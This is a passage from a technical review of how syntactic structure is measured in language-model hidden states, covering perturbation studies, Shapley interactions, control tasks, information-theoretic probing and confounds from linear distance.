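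Trees built from attention weights give similar results. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) describes a study of translation models in which the best attention head got 38.9% of directed links right, compared with 35.1% for a chain of adjacent words.

*StructLens* (2026) builds spanning trees directly from a model's token representations. Connections within short stretches of text became more common in the middle layers, and shuffling the tokens weakened this pattern. Since nearby words also tend to be close in the parse tree, the pattern could reflect either linear or syntactic distance.

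Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, separated the two more carefully by swapping words instead of hiding them. They ran Penn Treebank sentences through BERT-base before and after a swap, put the new hidden states back in the original word order, and measured how far they had moved. If Z contains the original hidden states and Z′ the new ones, both standardised, the distortion is

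‖Z − Z′‖ / √(Td),

where T is the number of words and d is the number of dimensions. The distortion is 0 if nothing changes and about 1.41 if the new hidden states are unrelated to the old ones. Standardising them prevents a few dominant dimensions from determining the result.

In one experiment, swapping two phrases caused less distortion than swapping two stretches of the same lengths that crossed phrase boundaries. The difference also appeared at words that had stayed in place.

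Another experiment tested distance more directly by swapping two neighbouring words. Their linear distance is 1, but their distance in the constituency tree varies. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "the" and "cabinet" belong to the same small phrase and are 2 edges apart, while 6 edges separate "cabinet" and "are". Each edge beyond the first two is a phrase boundary that the swap breaks.

Distortion increased with tree distance, and the effect grew from early to later layers. Alleman and colleagues found similar results in four related transformers. In untrained models, the distortion was the same for every kind of swap, so the transformer's design alone doesn't explain the effect.

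Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together more often, which could make swapping them less disruptive. To control for this, Alleman and colleagues added each pair's pointwise mutual information to a regression. This measure, log[p(w, v) / (p(w)p(v))], is high when words w and v appear together more often than their separate frequencies predict. In the last layer, crossing a phrase boundary increased distortion by about 0.042 without the control and 0.031 with it, so co-occurrence accounted for about a quarter of the effect. The remaining effect was statistically clear but small, given that a distortion of 1.41 means the representations are unrelated.

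The control accounts for how often the two words occur together, but not for how unlikely the whole sentence becomes after the swap. Breaking several phrase boundaries may produce a less likely sequence than breaking one, and BERT may be responding to that difference.

Alleman and colleagues also examined whether attention could explain the effect. They measured how much each word's attention weights changed after a swap. The changes were larger in later layers and usually increased with tree distance. When they controlled for these changes statistically, the correlation between distortion and tree distance fell substantially but did not disappear. Attention therefore seems to explain part of the effect, and the rest probably comes from changes already present in the previous layer's vectors. The evidence is correlational because they didn't alter the attention weights directly.

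### Joint effects on a prediction

A model may combine two words in a way that we can't detect from each word's separate effect. Suppose a model gives "sandwich" a probability of 0.30 as the next word after "peanut butter". The probability falls to 0.10 if we hide "peanut", 0.05 if we hide "butter", and 0.01 if we hide both.

The probability is 0.01 with neither word visible. Revealing only "butter" raises it by 0.09, and revealing only "peanut" raises it by 0.04. If these effects simply added up, the probability with both words visible would be 0.14. It is actually 0.30, so the interaction is 0.16.

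Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, applied this idea to every possible output word at once. If f is the model's list of output probabilities, and the subscripts show which tokens are hidden, the interaction between tokens A and B is

‖f − f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub> + f<sub>AB</sub>‖ / ‖f‖.

This formula approximates a Shapley interaction, named after a method in game theory for dividing credit among cooperating players. An exact calculation would consider every combination of the other tokens, which is impractical for long inputs. The formula gives only the size of an interaction, so it doesn't distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that make each other redundant.

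Singhvi and colleagues measured interactions in Wikipedia passages of up to 50 tokens and took syntactic distances from an automatic parser. They hid tokens by replacing them with the padding token, which normally fills unused space. Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart and when the pair was further from the word being predicted.

Both kinds of linear distance could therefore create a false link between interaction and syntax. To prevent this, Singhvi and colleagues grouped pairs that had the same values for both linear distances, then calculated the Spearman correlation between interaction and syntactic distance within each group. A negative correlation means that, among pairs equally far apart in the string, words closer in the tree interact more strongly.

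In BERT, a masked model that predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, all the statistically significant correlations were negative. They were particularly strong when the two tokens were far apart in the string, so syntactic closeness seems to preserve interactions that would otherwise fade with linear distance.

In GPT-2, an autoregressive model that predicts the next word from earlier ones, the significant correlations were also negative but weaker. Its interactions at short linear distances were much larger than BERT's. Singhvi and colleagues concluded that masked models rely more on syntax and autoregressive models more on position. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, an earlier account of the work, had reached the same conclusion.

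In the published version, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) report that interactions in autoregressive models correlate with syntactic closeness, and their abstract does not claim this for masked models. The 2024 and 2025 versions therefore both report a link between interaction and syntax in GPT-2-style models, but the claim that masked models rely on syntax more is not well established.

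The choice of interaction measure may also matter. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) tested several measures on models that had perfectly learned artificial languages with known grammars. Some measures recovered the grammatical rules, but only under specific configurations.

### What the three methods can detect

The methods differ in how well they separate syntactic from linear distance. Swapping neighbouring words removes differences in linear distance but doesn't test pairs that are further apart. Shapley interactions cover many linear distances, but they measure the model's output, so they can't show which layer holds syntactic information. RSA can examine any layer, but how well it controls for linear distance depends on the sentences used. Lepori and McCoy's sentences partly controlled for it by making the subject the more distant noun. Chrupała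 and Alishahi compared whole trees and didn't control for it.

All three methods could give a positive result even if the model doesn't represent distance as a number. A model that tracked each phrase boundary separately would respond more strongly when a swap broke more boundaries, even if it never combined them into a distance. A verb's hidden state could also reflect its subject because the model had identified the subject's grammatical role.

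Shapley interactions are the most closely tied to behaviour, since they measure changes in predictions. But hiding an input token affects everything the model computes from it, so the method can't show that a stored distance caused the change. Testing for that cause requires changing the hidden states, as activation patching does.

Without a trained probe, Wu and colleagues recovered about 52% of links, while structural probes on BERT recover about 80% on comparable English data. Some of that gap may come from structure that the probe learned from annotated trees. The rest may come from information that is in BERT's hidden states but affects the response to masking too little for an untrained method to find it.

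## How much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself?

A powerful enough probe can learn to parse from its training sentences, so its score may reflect the probe more than the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a small neural network to find each word's head from the output of an untrained recurrent layer, and it was right for 86.5% of words. With hidden states from the trained model ELMo, the same kind of network reached 92.5%, only 6 points more.

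### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring a probe's own ability with a control task, which has random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the real task's 45 tags. The word keeps that tag wherever it appears, so "the" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

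Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes each tag 95 of 100 test words correctly, but on the control task, one gets 90 of the random tags right and the other gets 60. Their selectivities are 5 and 35. The first probe could have reached most of its real score by memorising words, so its 95 is weaker evidence about what the hidden states encode.

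The table gives results for ELMo's first recurrent layer on the Penn Treebank. The bilinear probe scores every possible pair of a word and its head with one learned matrix.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Finding the head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
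| | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

In tagging, the hidden layer added 0.1 points to the score on the real task and 21.6 to the score on the random control task. Shrinking the layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. In finding heads, the hidden layer added 3.3 points on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about trees. But the probe with the hidden layer learned the control task slightly better than the real one.

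Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear tagging probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Words are apparently easier to identify from the first layer, so its small lead in accuracy may come from the probe memorising words.

A control task tests only for the shortcut it imitates, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states really encode the property. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have succeeded by recognising where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state came from, so the paper randomised labels by position instead of by word. A syntactic probe can also exploit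 position, and assigning random tags to words doesn't test for that.

### Why distances need a different control

Unlike tags, distances in a tree have to be consistent with one another. For example, two words that are each 1 step from a third must be 2 steps apart. Assigning a random number to each pair would break this rule, and a probe could then fail because the numbers don't describe a tree.

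Hewitt and Liang's control task for predicting syntactic heads randomly assigns each vocabulary word one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These attachments don't form trees. If "keys" attaches to itself in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", no path joins it to the other words, so its distance from them is undefined.

Another option is to give each pair of vocabulary words a random label. But 10,000 words form 100 million ordered pairs, and most pairs in the test sentences would never have occurred in training. The probe would then get a low control score because the pairs were unfamiliar, even if it was good at memorising.

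In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) probed RoBERTa for the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words, and for whether a single word begins, continues or ends a phrase or forms one alone. Selectivity was 59.9 for the pair task and only 16.9 for the single-word task, but the two tasks had almost the same margin over an untrained BERT, 26.5 and 27.3 points. Arps and colleagues point out that the control is inherently harder for pairs, so the two selectivities are not comparable.

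Limisiewicz and Mareček kept their control targets consistent by generating random trees. These trees follow no rule that could carry over to new sentences, so the researchers scored the probe on its own training sentences. Even there, the structural probe's correlation with the random distances was 0.242, compared with 0.843 for real syntactic distances in unseen sentences. They suspect the probe reached 0.242 by learning general properties of trees, such as the consistency rule.

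This is good evidence that the structural probe doesn't memorise whole sentences. It could still memorise facts about words, such as that "the" is usually one step from a noun just after it. The comparison can't rule this out, because such facts help with real trees but not with random ones. Hewitt and Manning's baselines partly address this by showing how well a probe does with context-free or randomly mixed word vectors. Agarwal and colleagues used another control, in which the distances between words don't come from a parse tree.

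### The sentence already contains the tree

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be simple. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between a linguistic property T and the hidden states R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the average uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden states are known.

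A model computes its hidden states R from the sentence S alone, and computation can't add information about T that S lacks, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different hidden states, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so I(T; R) can't be smaller than I(T; S) either, and the two are equal.

The amount of syntactic information is therefore the same in every model that keeps sentences distinct, however well it has learned language. A real probe gives only a lower bound on this amount, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. On this definition, there is no reason to prefer a simple probe, and no difference between finding syntax in the hidden states and learning to parse from them.

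Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. A lookup table with no trained parameters would solve the tagging control for every word in the training data. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising is part of knowing a language. The control also removes ambiguity by giving each word a single random tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb.

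*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. This probe had the lowest selectivity of those compared, but it ranked best on another test in the same paper. Hidden states can help a probe predict random tags if they make words easy to identify, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers suggests.

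Pimentel and colleagues then estimated how much BERT's hidden states add to context-free word vectors. They trained deep networks to predict the relation between a word and its head in 11 languages, using multilingual BERT. In English, the uncertainty about the relation was 4.48 bits. The word vectors reduced it to 1.00 bit and BERT reduced it to 0.45. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of the original uncertainty, the largest gain in any of the languages. They conclude that BERT adds little, but context also removed 55% of the uncertainty that the word vectors left.

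In part-of-speech tagging, BERT did no better than the word vectors in six languages, and its estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's hidden states also identify the words, so the probes had failed to extract information that was there. Because of results like this, Pimentel and colleagues ask researchers to define ease of extraction, which they see as the real reason for interest in simple probes.

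### What it costs to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one definition of ease. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A shared probe lets her use fewer bits. If it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. With 45 equally likely tags and no probe, each label takes 5.5 bits.

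Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits used to convey it. One method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The other, the online code, avoids sending them. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and she and Bob both train the same probe on those labels. She uses it to send the next portion, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total is low only if the probe can learn from few examples.

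Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control. The table gives variational code lengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags (%) | Accuracy: random tags (%) | Cost: real tags | Cost: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free input | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

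At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but encoding them took over 60% more bits because the probe needed a more complex rule. At the first recurrent layer, with about 950,000 words to label, the real tags took about 0.09 bits each and the random ones about 0.5. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at the input layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

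Training helped less with dependency relations. Sending the relation labels took 158 kilobits with context-free vectors, 103 with an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers and 80 with the trained first layer. Random mixing of context therefore accounted for 55 of the 78 kilobits saved. Voita and Titov studied only ELMo and only labels, so their experiments don't show how many kilobits it would take to send syntactic distances using a transformer's vectors.

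### Information beyond a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied to the argument about mutual information. An encrypted document and its readable version contain the same information about the document's topic, because mutual information ignores how hard a document is to decode, but the readable version is more useful. Similarly, BERT can be useful by making a sentence's syntax easier to read, even though it adds no information.

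Researchers can measure usable information, meaning the information that a chosen family of probes, such as all linear ones, can extract. The choice of family is a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. For the structural probe, the hypothesis is that after one linear map, the squared distance between two tokens' vectors matches their syntactic distance. This justifies using a simple probe even if simplicity doesn't stop it from learning the task itself. A more powerful probe tests a different and weaker hypothesis.

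Hewitt and colleagues also changed how researchers subtract a baseline. Suppose word identity alone can tag 90% of words, and a hidden state contains only the information needed to tag the other 10%. A probe on the hidden state would score far below the word-identity baseline, as if the model had learned nothing. Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline vector and the hidden state together and another on the baseline vector alone, then subtracts the second score from the first. The difference measures what the hidden state adds to word identity, which in this example is the ability to tag the remaining 10%.

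Conditional probing answers the question that selectivity raised about ELMo's layers. With ordinary subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers came from word information that the second layer had lost. For dependency relations, the gap shrank by a smaller share, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. In the transformer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information beyond the input vectors lasted into much deeper layers than ordinary probing had suggested.

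### A probe with the power of an attention head

Researchers could also choose the family of probes based on the model's design. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that might use the information. Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that combines information from several tokens, so their probe is an attention head with new query and key matrices trained on treebanks.

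The probe computes attention weights between words in the usual way. A tree's score is the product of the weights on its links. Its probability is that score divided by the total score of all possible trees. The number of trees grows too quickly with sentence length to list them all, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the total score directly.

In English, the syntax tree of an average sentence carried an estimated 31.2 bits of information, enough to pick out one of about 2.5 billion equally likely trees. The attention probe extracted 28.0 bits (90%) from multilingual BERT, 27.7 (89%) from ALBERT and 25.5 (82%) from RoBERTa. The best layers were again in the middle or just above it. The probe extracted much less from an untrained transformer, so the result depends on what the models learned in training. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the 31.2 bits is an estimate from a deep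 network, and a better parser might give a higher one.

A version with identical query and key matrices, meant to resemble the structural probe, extracted at most 23 bits. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that structural probes underestimate what attention could use. But part of the difference may have little to do with distance. Identical matrices give a pair of words the same score in both directions, so this version can distinguish heads from dependents only through its choice of root.

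None of BERT's own attention heads computed weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. Several heads might each handle part of the tree, or BERT might not use most of the syntax available to it. Unlike BERT's heads, the probe's matrices were trained on parse trees, so the 90% is an upper limit on what one head could use.

### The same parameters with a different goal

Even with the hidden states and the form of the probe fixed, the training goal can change the score. The parser that Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared with the structural probe learns the same matrix B. Its loss is the total predicted length of the true tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree:

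Σ<sub>(i,j) in true tree</sub> d<sub>B</sub>(i, j) − min<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>(i,j) in t</sub> d<sub>B</sub>(i, j).

The parser's loss is zero when no other tree is shorter than the true one. In the earlier example with "keys", "cabinet", "are" and "rusty", the three true links had predicted distances of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6, a total of 3.6. The minimum spanning tree used 1.3 instead of 1.6, for a total of 3.3, so the parser's loss would be 0.3. Raising the distance between "cabinet" and "are" from 1.3 to 1.7 makes the true tree the shortest, and the loss falls to zero. The structural probe's loss is still 0.30 then, and its training would keep adjusting all six distances.

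The parser's 11.1-point UUAS advantage in English therefore came entirely from training. The same distance function could recover many more links than the structural probe had found, so a structural probe's UUAS is only a lower bound on what that function can recover. BERT-large's lead over an untrained recurrent layer in Hewitt and Manning's study was about twice as large, at 22.7 points. The studies used different models and treebanks, but an 11.1-point difference is still too large to ignore when comparing models across papers. It can't be predicted from a probe's selectivity or parameter count.

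The full seven-word example shows how the parser could still have the lower distance correlation. If a method predicts a distance of 1 for every linked pair and 2 for every other pair, its minimum spanning tree is exactly right and UUAS is 100%. But the average distance correlation is only about 0.79, because the method predicts the same distance for words 2, 3 and 4 steps apart. Counting steps in the predicted tree would restore the true distances and raise the correlation to 1.

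Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied this correction to both methods by building a tree from each one's predictions and measuring new distances along it. The gap in correlation almost disappeared, with the parser ahead by an average of 0.0006. Most of the structural probe's advantage had therefore come from how it ranked words that aren't directly linked, and a tree can largely reconstruct that ranking. The parser's higher UUAS didn't give it a clear lead in correlation because a single wrong link can change the distances between many pairs.

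This is part of their case for UUAS, along with its long use in parsing research. They also see little reason for a probe to differ from a small parser. A reviewer objected that a parser imposes a tree on its predictions, so it can't show that the model's hidden states form a tree on their own. They replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances.

The reply is fair about supervision. But only the uncorrected correlation, taken before an algorithm rebuilds the distances from a tree, tests whether the hidden states give the right distance ranking for pairs of tokens that aren't directly linked. The structural probe is better for this test.

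## How much of the measured syntactic distance is really linear distance?

Words that are close in a sentence also tend to be close in its parse tree. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the average tree distance is 1.7 steps for neighbouring words, 2.4 for words two apart and 2.8 for words three apart. The average falls for words further apart, because the link between "keys" and "rusty" shortens the path between them.

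Most syntactic links in newspaper text are short. For each relation in the Penn Treebank, Vigneaux and colleagues list the linear distance within which 90% of its links fall. This distance is 2 for adjectives and auxiliaries, 3 for articles, 4 for direct objects, 7 for subjects and 17 for adverbial clauses. By their counts, relations for which it is 4 or less make up 59% of the links in the training data. A probe can therefore score well by favouring nearby words.

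### What linear distance alone can explain

Simple arithmetic limits how much of a score can come from linear distance. Linking every word to the next one gives a UUAS of 48.9%. This chain has as many links as the true tree, so 48.9% of the true links must join neighbours. The probe on BERT-large scored 82.5%. Even if it found all of the links between neighbours, the other 33.6 points must come from the 51.1% of links that join non-adjacent words, so it found at least 66% of those. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 21% for the untrained recurrent layer.

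Distance correlation has a similar limit. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained. Linear distance (0.58) therefore explains 34% of the variation in the ranking of tree distances, and BERT-large's predictions (0.87) explain 76%. This means the predictions account for at least 63% of the variation that linear distance doesn't explain, compared with 30% for the untrained layer. These figures are approximate because the published correlations are averages over many words.

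So the probe on BERT can't be reading linear distance alone. But it could be combining word order with simple facts about words, for example that an article usually belongs to the next noun.

### Reading the neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much information a hidden state contains about the words around it. They trained a small neural network to predict, from a single hidden state, the word a fixed number of places away. They used 43,124 training examples from the English Web Treebank, and the network had 8,282 possible words to choose from.

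With BERT-base, it named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. At the input layer, before attention has mixed in any context, accuracy was between 6% and 12% for all these positions. The representations probably contain more information about nearby words than these scores show, since the test gave no credit for similar words, such as another form of the same verb.

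Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis", that a syntactic probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that researchers should reject this hypothesis before claiming to have found linguistic structure, and that the usual baselines can't rule it out. For example, an untrained recurrent layer mixes in context, but a trained model may outperform it simply by preserving the neighbouring words better.

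The hypothesis also provides another explanation for the peak in the middle layers. The next and previous words were easiest to read from layers 2 and 3, but words two or three places away were easiest to read around layers 5 and 6. A parsing probe needs that wider context, so it might do best in the middle layers even if those layers contained no tree.

The hypothesis is least convincing for long links, because the identities of distant words are hard to recover. But hidden states also carry more general features of other words. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, probed five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". In GPT, a left-to-right model, the subject's number (singular or plural) could be recovered almost perfectly from every word after it. In BERT, the subject's number was also easy to recover from the other words, but its gender only about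 75% of the time. Follow-up tests suggested that proximity did not explain these patterns, and that general features were more robustly encoded than word identity. A probe might therefore link a verb to its subject by matching their number, without the model representing any distance between them.

### Three ways to separate the distances

Researchers can sort links by linear distance and score each group separately. The chain of adjacent words gets every link right at distance 1 and none at any greater distance, so success on longer links must come from something other than adjacency. However, the groups also contain different kinds of links. Many short links attach articles and adjectives to nouns, while long links often join clauses.

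Regression estimates the effect of linear distance while holding other measured properties constant. It works poorly when two properties nearly always change together, and it can't adjust for unmeasured properties.

The third method is to write sentences that vary one property at a time. This gives the clearest comparison, but the sentences may differ from the probe's training text, and that difference could cause errors.

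### Controlled sentences and attractors

Diego-Simón and colleagues combined these approaches. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank. They measured the share of true links each probe recovered.

In natural text, the probes recovered links less often as linear distance increased and as the head got deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10, they did about as well as unmodified hidden states. The words' predictability made little difference. To compare these factors, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the polar probe would find a given link. Linear distance and depth were much more useful to the classifier than either word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word.

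Their 80,000 controlled sentences use a small vocabulary and four constructions.

| Construction | Example | Result for subject–verb links |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Recovery fell by about 40 points once the two words were three apart |
| Prepositional phrase | The mouse by the cat moves | Probes often linked both nouns to the verb |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat chases moves | Recovery was higher for inner pairs, which are deeper but closer together |
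| Right branching | The cat believes that the mouse moves | Recovery fell with depth, then partly rose for the last pair |

The sentences with adverbs are the cleanest test of linear distance because the adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun. But some contain long strings of adverbs, such as "gently eagerly playfully happily and nervously", which are rare in ordinary text, so part of the 40-point fall may be due to how unusual the sentences are.

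Factors other than linear distance also affected how often the probes recovered syntactic links. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are always adjacent, but the probes recovered their link less often in sentences with more levels of embedding. Unmodified hidden states did as well as the probes on these pairs, presumably because the words were adjacent. Linear distance was also constant in right-branching sentences, so depth or position in the sentence must explain the differences in recovery there.

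A single attractor was enough to cause parsing errors. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the attractor "cat" is next to the verb, and the polar probe tended to link both "mouse" and "cat" to "moves". A tree with both links can't also link the two nouns, because that would form a loop. Incorrect parses outnumbered correct ones, although BERT-large did somewhat better than the left-to-right models. Diego-Simón and colleagues give "The keys to the cabinet are big" as an example that causes this error.

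The polar probe made more errors when both nouns had the same grammatical number, so that the verb form fitted either. It also made more errors when the verb disagreed with its subject. The probe therefore seems to rely partly on number, which Klafka and Ettinger found spread across the words of a sentence. Hewitt and Manning's blog post reported little effect from a disagreeing verb, but it showed only four sentences.

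Despite these errors, the probes far outperformed a baseline that used linear distance plus random noise to break ties. Their predictions are biased towards nearby words but also contain much other information.

### Which relations the probes recover

An average over all links hides large differences between grammatical relations, so Vigneaux and colleagues scored each of 42 relations separately on the Penn Treebank. In all five of their normally trained models, recovery averaged across relations fell steeply over the first few words of linear distance and then levelled off.

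They fitted this decline with the formula a + b ln δ, where δ is linear distance and a and b are separate constants for each relation and layer. Under this formula, each doubling of the distance lowers the result by the same number of points. The formula fitted most relations reasonably well, with a median R² of 0.78 in BERT-base and between 0.59 and 0.75 in the other models. For negation and auxiliary verbs in BERT-base, the fit was almost perfect.

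Clausal complements were an exception. In "She said the keys were rusty", this relation links "said" to "rusty". These links cover the widest range of distances in the data, but a linear probe on BERT-base recovered the long ones about as well as the short ones.

Frequency did not explain why some relations were easier to recover than others. Adverbial clauses and passive auxiliaries were about equally common in the evaluation data (293 and 286 links), but passive auxiliaries were among the easiest relations to recover and adverbial clauses were among the hardest.

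Vigneaux and colleagues then used a regression to predict each relation's recovery from three properties. They gave relations with more links more weight, because their scores are less noisy. For BERT-base, the result was

recovery = 1.045 − 0.252μ + 0.163s − 0.082H,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of ln δ for the relation, and H is the diversity of its head words. If two relations differ only in that one typically spans four times the distance, its predicted recovery is 35 points lower. The positive coefficient for s means that, for the same μ, relations with more varied distances are easier to recover. The researchers suggest that this is because such relations have more very short links.

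H measures how varied a relation's head words are, in bits, and counts similar words as less varied:

H = −Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> Z<sub>xy</sub> p(y).

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links that have x as the head, and Z<sub>xy</sub> is the cosine similarity of the vectors for x and y, with negative values set to 0. For a relation with two equally common heads, H is 1 bit if their vectors are at right angles and 0.15 bits if their similarity is 0.8. Each extra bit of H lowers predicted recovery by about 8 points.

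The researchers took these similarities from a separate set of word vectors, but BERT's own hidden states gave almost the same result. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect. The researchers conjecture, but have not tested, that attention heads are worse at connecting a dependent to its syntactic head when the possible heads are very different from one another.

The three properties explained 74% of the variance between relations in BERT-base and between 61% and 75% in the other four models. These percentages describe how well the properties predict which relations are hard to recover, not how much of the probe's score comes from linear distance. A probe that measured real syntactic distance, but less accurately over longer spans, could give the same figures. The regression also has only 42 data points. Relations with long links often join clauses, so linear distance may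 partly stand in for sentence complexity.

### Models trained on shuffled text

A model trained on sentences with shuffled words should have little chance to learn grammar from word order, so probing it could show how well a probe does when the model lacks that knowledge. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained several versions of RoBERTa for this purpose in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They shuffled only the training text and used normal sentences for the probes.

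The table shows how often two parser-like probes found the correct head on the Penn Treebank. The last column shows how often the model itself preferred the correct verb form in sentences with at least one noun between the subject and the verb, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | Linear probe (%) | Non-linear probe (%) | Correct verb form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 66.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
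| Sentences shuffled in four-word chunks | 66.5 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Sentences shuffled word by word | 57.2 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 57.3 | 80.1 | 65.4 |

The linear probe did equally well on the normal model and the model trained on four-word chunks, but the normal model chose the right verb form much more often. The chunks preserve most syntactic links between nearby words, so a model can learn local patterns from them and still fail to connect a verb to a distant subject. A good average score on a parsing probe can therefore hide a serious weakness with links between distant words.

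The last model never saw which words occur together, yet the probes scored about as well on it as on the model trained on fully shuffled sentences. Much of these probes' success must come from word identity, position and what the probes learned from the treebank. (Sinha and colleagues consider this model's verb scores unreliable, because it gave both forms almost no probability.)

By contrast, the structural probe did no better than random trees when Vigneaux and colleagues applied it to the model trained on fully shuffled sentences. Its UUAS never exceeded 9.3% and was similar at every layer, including the input.

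Missing syntax can't easily explain this result, because even context-free word vectors did much better in 2019, and the shuffled model's input vectors contain positions as well as words. Sinha and colleagues used more powerful probes, which may explain some of the difference from their 57.2%, but not a fall to chance.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found information about word order in the same model. They trained a linear regression to predict a word's position from its final hidden state. The R² was 0.60 for the shuffled model, compared with 0.68 for the normal model and 0.03 for a model without position vectors. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so the regression couldn't succeed by memorising where particular words tend to occur. A structural probe should be able to use this much position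 information to find many of the links between neighbouring words.

The 9.3% therefore probably reflects a problem in loading the model, extracting its vectors or matching them to words, and it shouldn't count as evidence that syntactic distance disappears without ordered training text. The shuffled model was also meant to show that the scoring method did not cause the decline with linear distance. Its recovery was nearly the same at every distance, but random trees would give the same result because they include every pair with equal probability.

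Ravishankar and colleagues also explained how a model can learn about order from shuffled text. The original procedure shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. Short sentences also often kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Even shuffling after the split left a weak signal, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. In a small model trained on randomly drawn words, the position vectors showed a pattern only when the short sentences were made of different words from the long ones.

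They then trained a bilinear probe to find each word's head and grouped its accuracy by the linear distance between the word and its head. The shuffled model's accuracy was closest to the normal model's on links between neighbouring words. For the model without position vectors, the accuracy gap from the normal model grew almost steadily with distance.

Sinha and colleagues concluded that word order matters little in training and that probes may be poor tests of syntax. The later results showed that the shuffled models had learned something about local order, which qualifies the first conclusion. This also supports their doubt about probes, because local order helps most with the short links that dominate a probe's average score.

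### Why recovery falls with distance

Part of the decline may come from building a tree from the predicted distances. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the link between "keys" and "rusty" joins a group of five words to a group of two. Ten pairs of words connect these groups, and any of the nine wrong pairs could replace the true link if the probe predicted too small a distance for it. Only five wrong pairs could replace the link between the first "the" and "keys". Links between clauses join larger groups and also tend to be long. Recovery could therefore fall with linear distance even if the probe's errors were equally large for all pairs. Grouping links by linear distance doesn't remove this effect.

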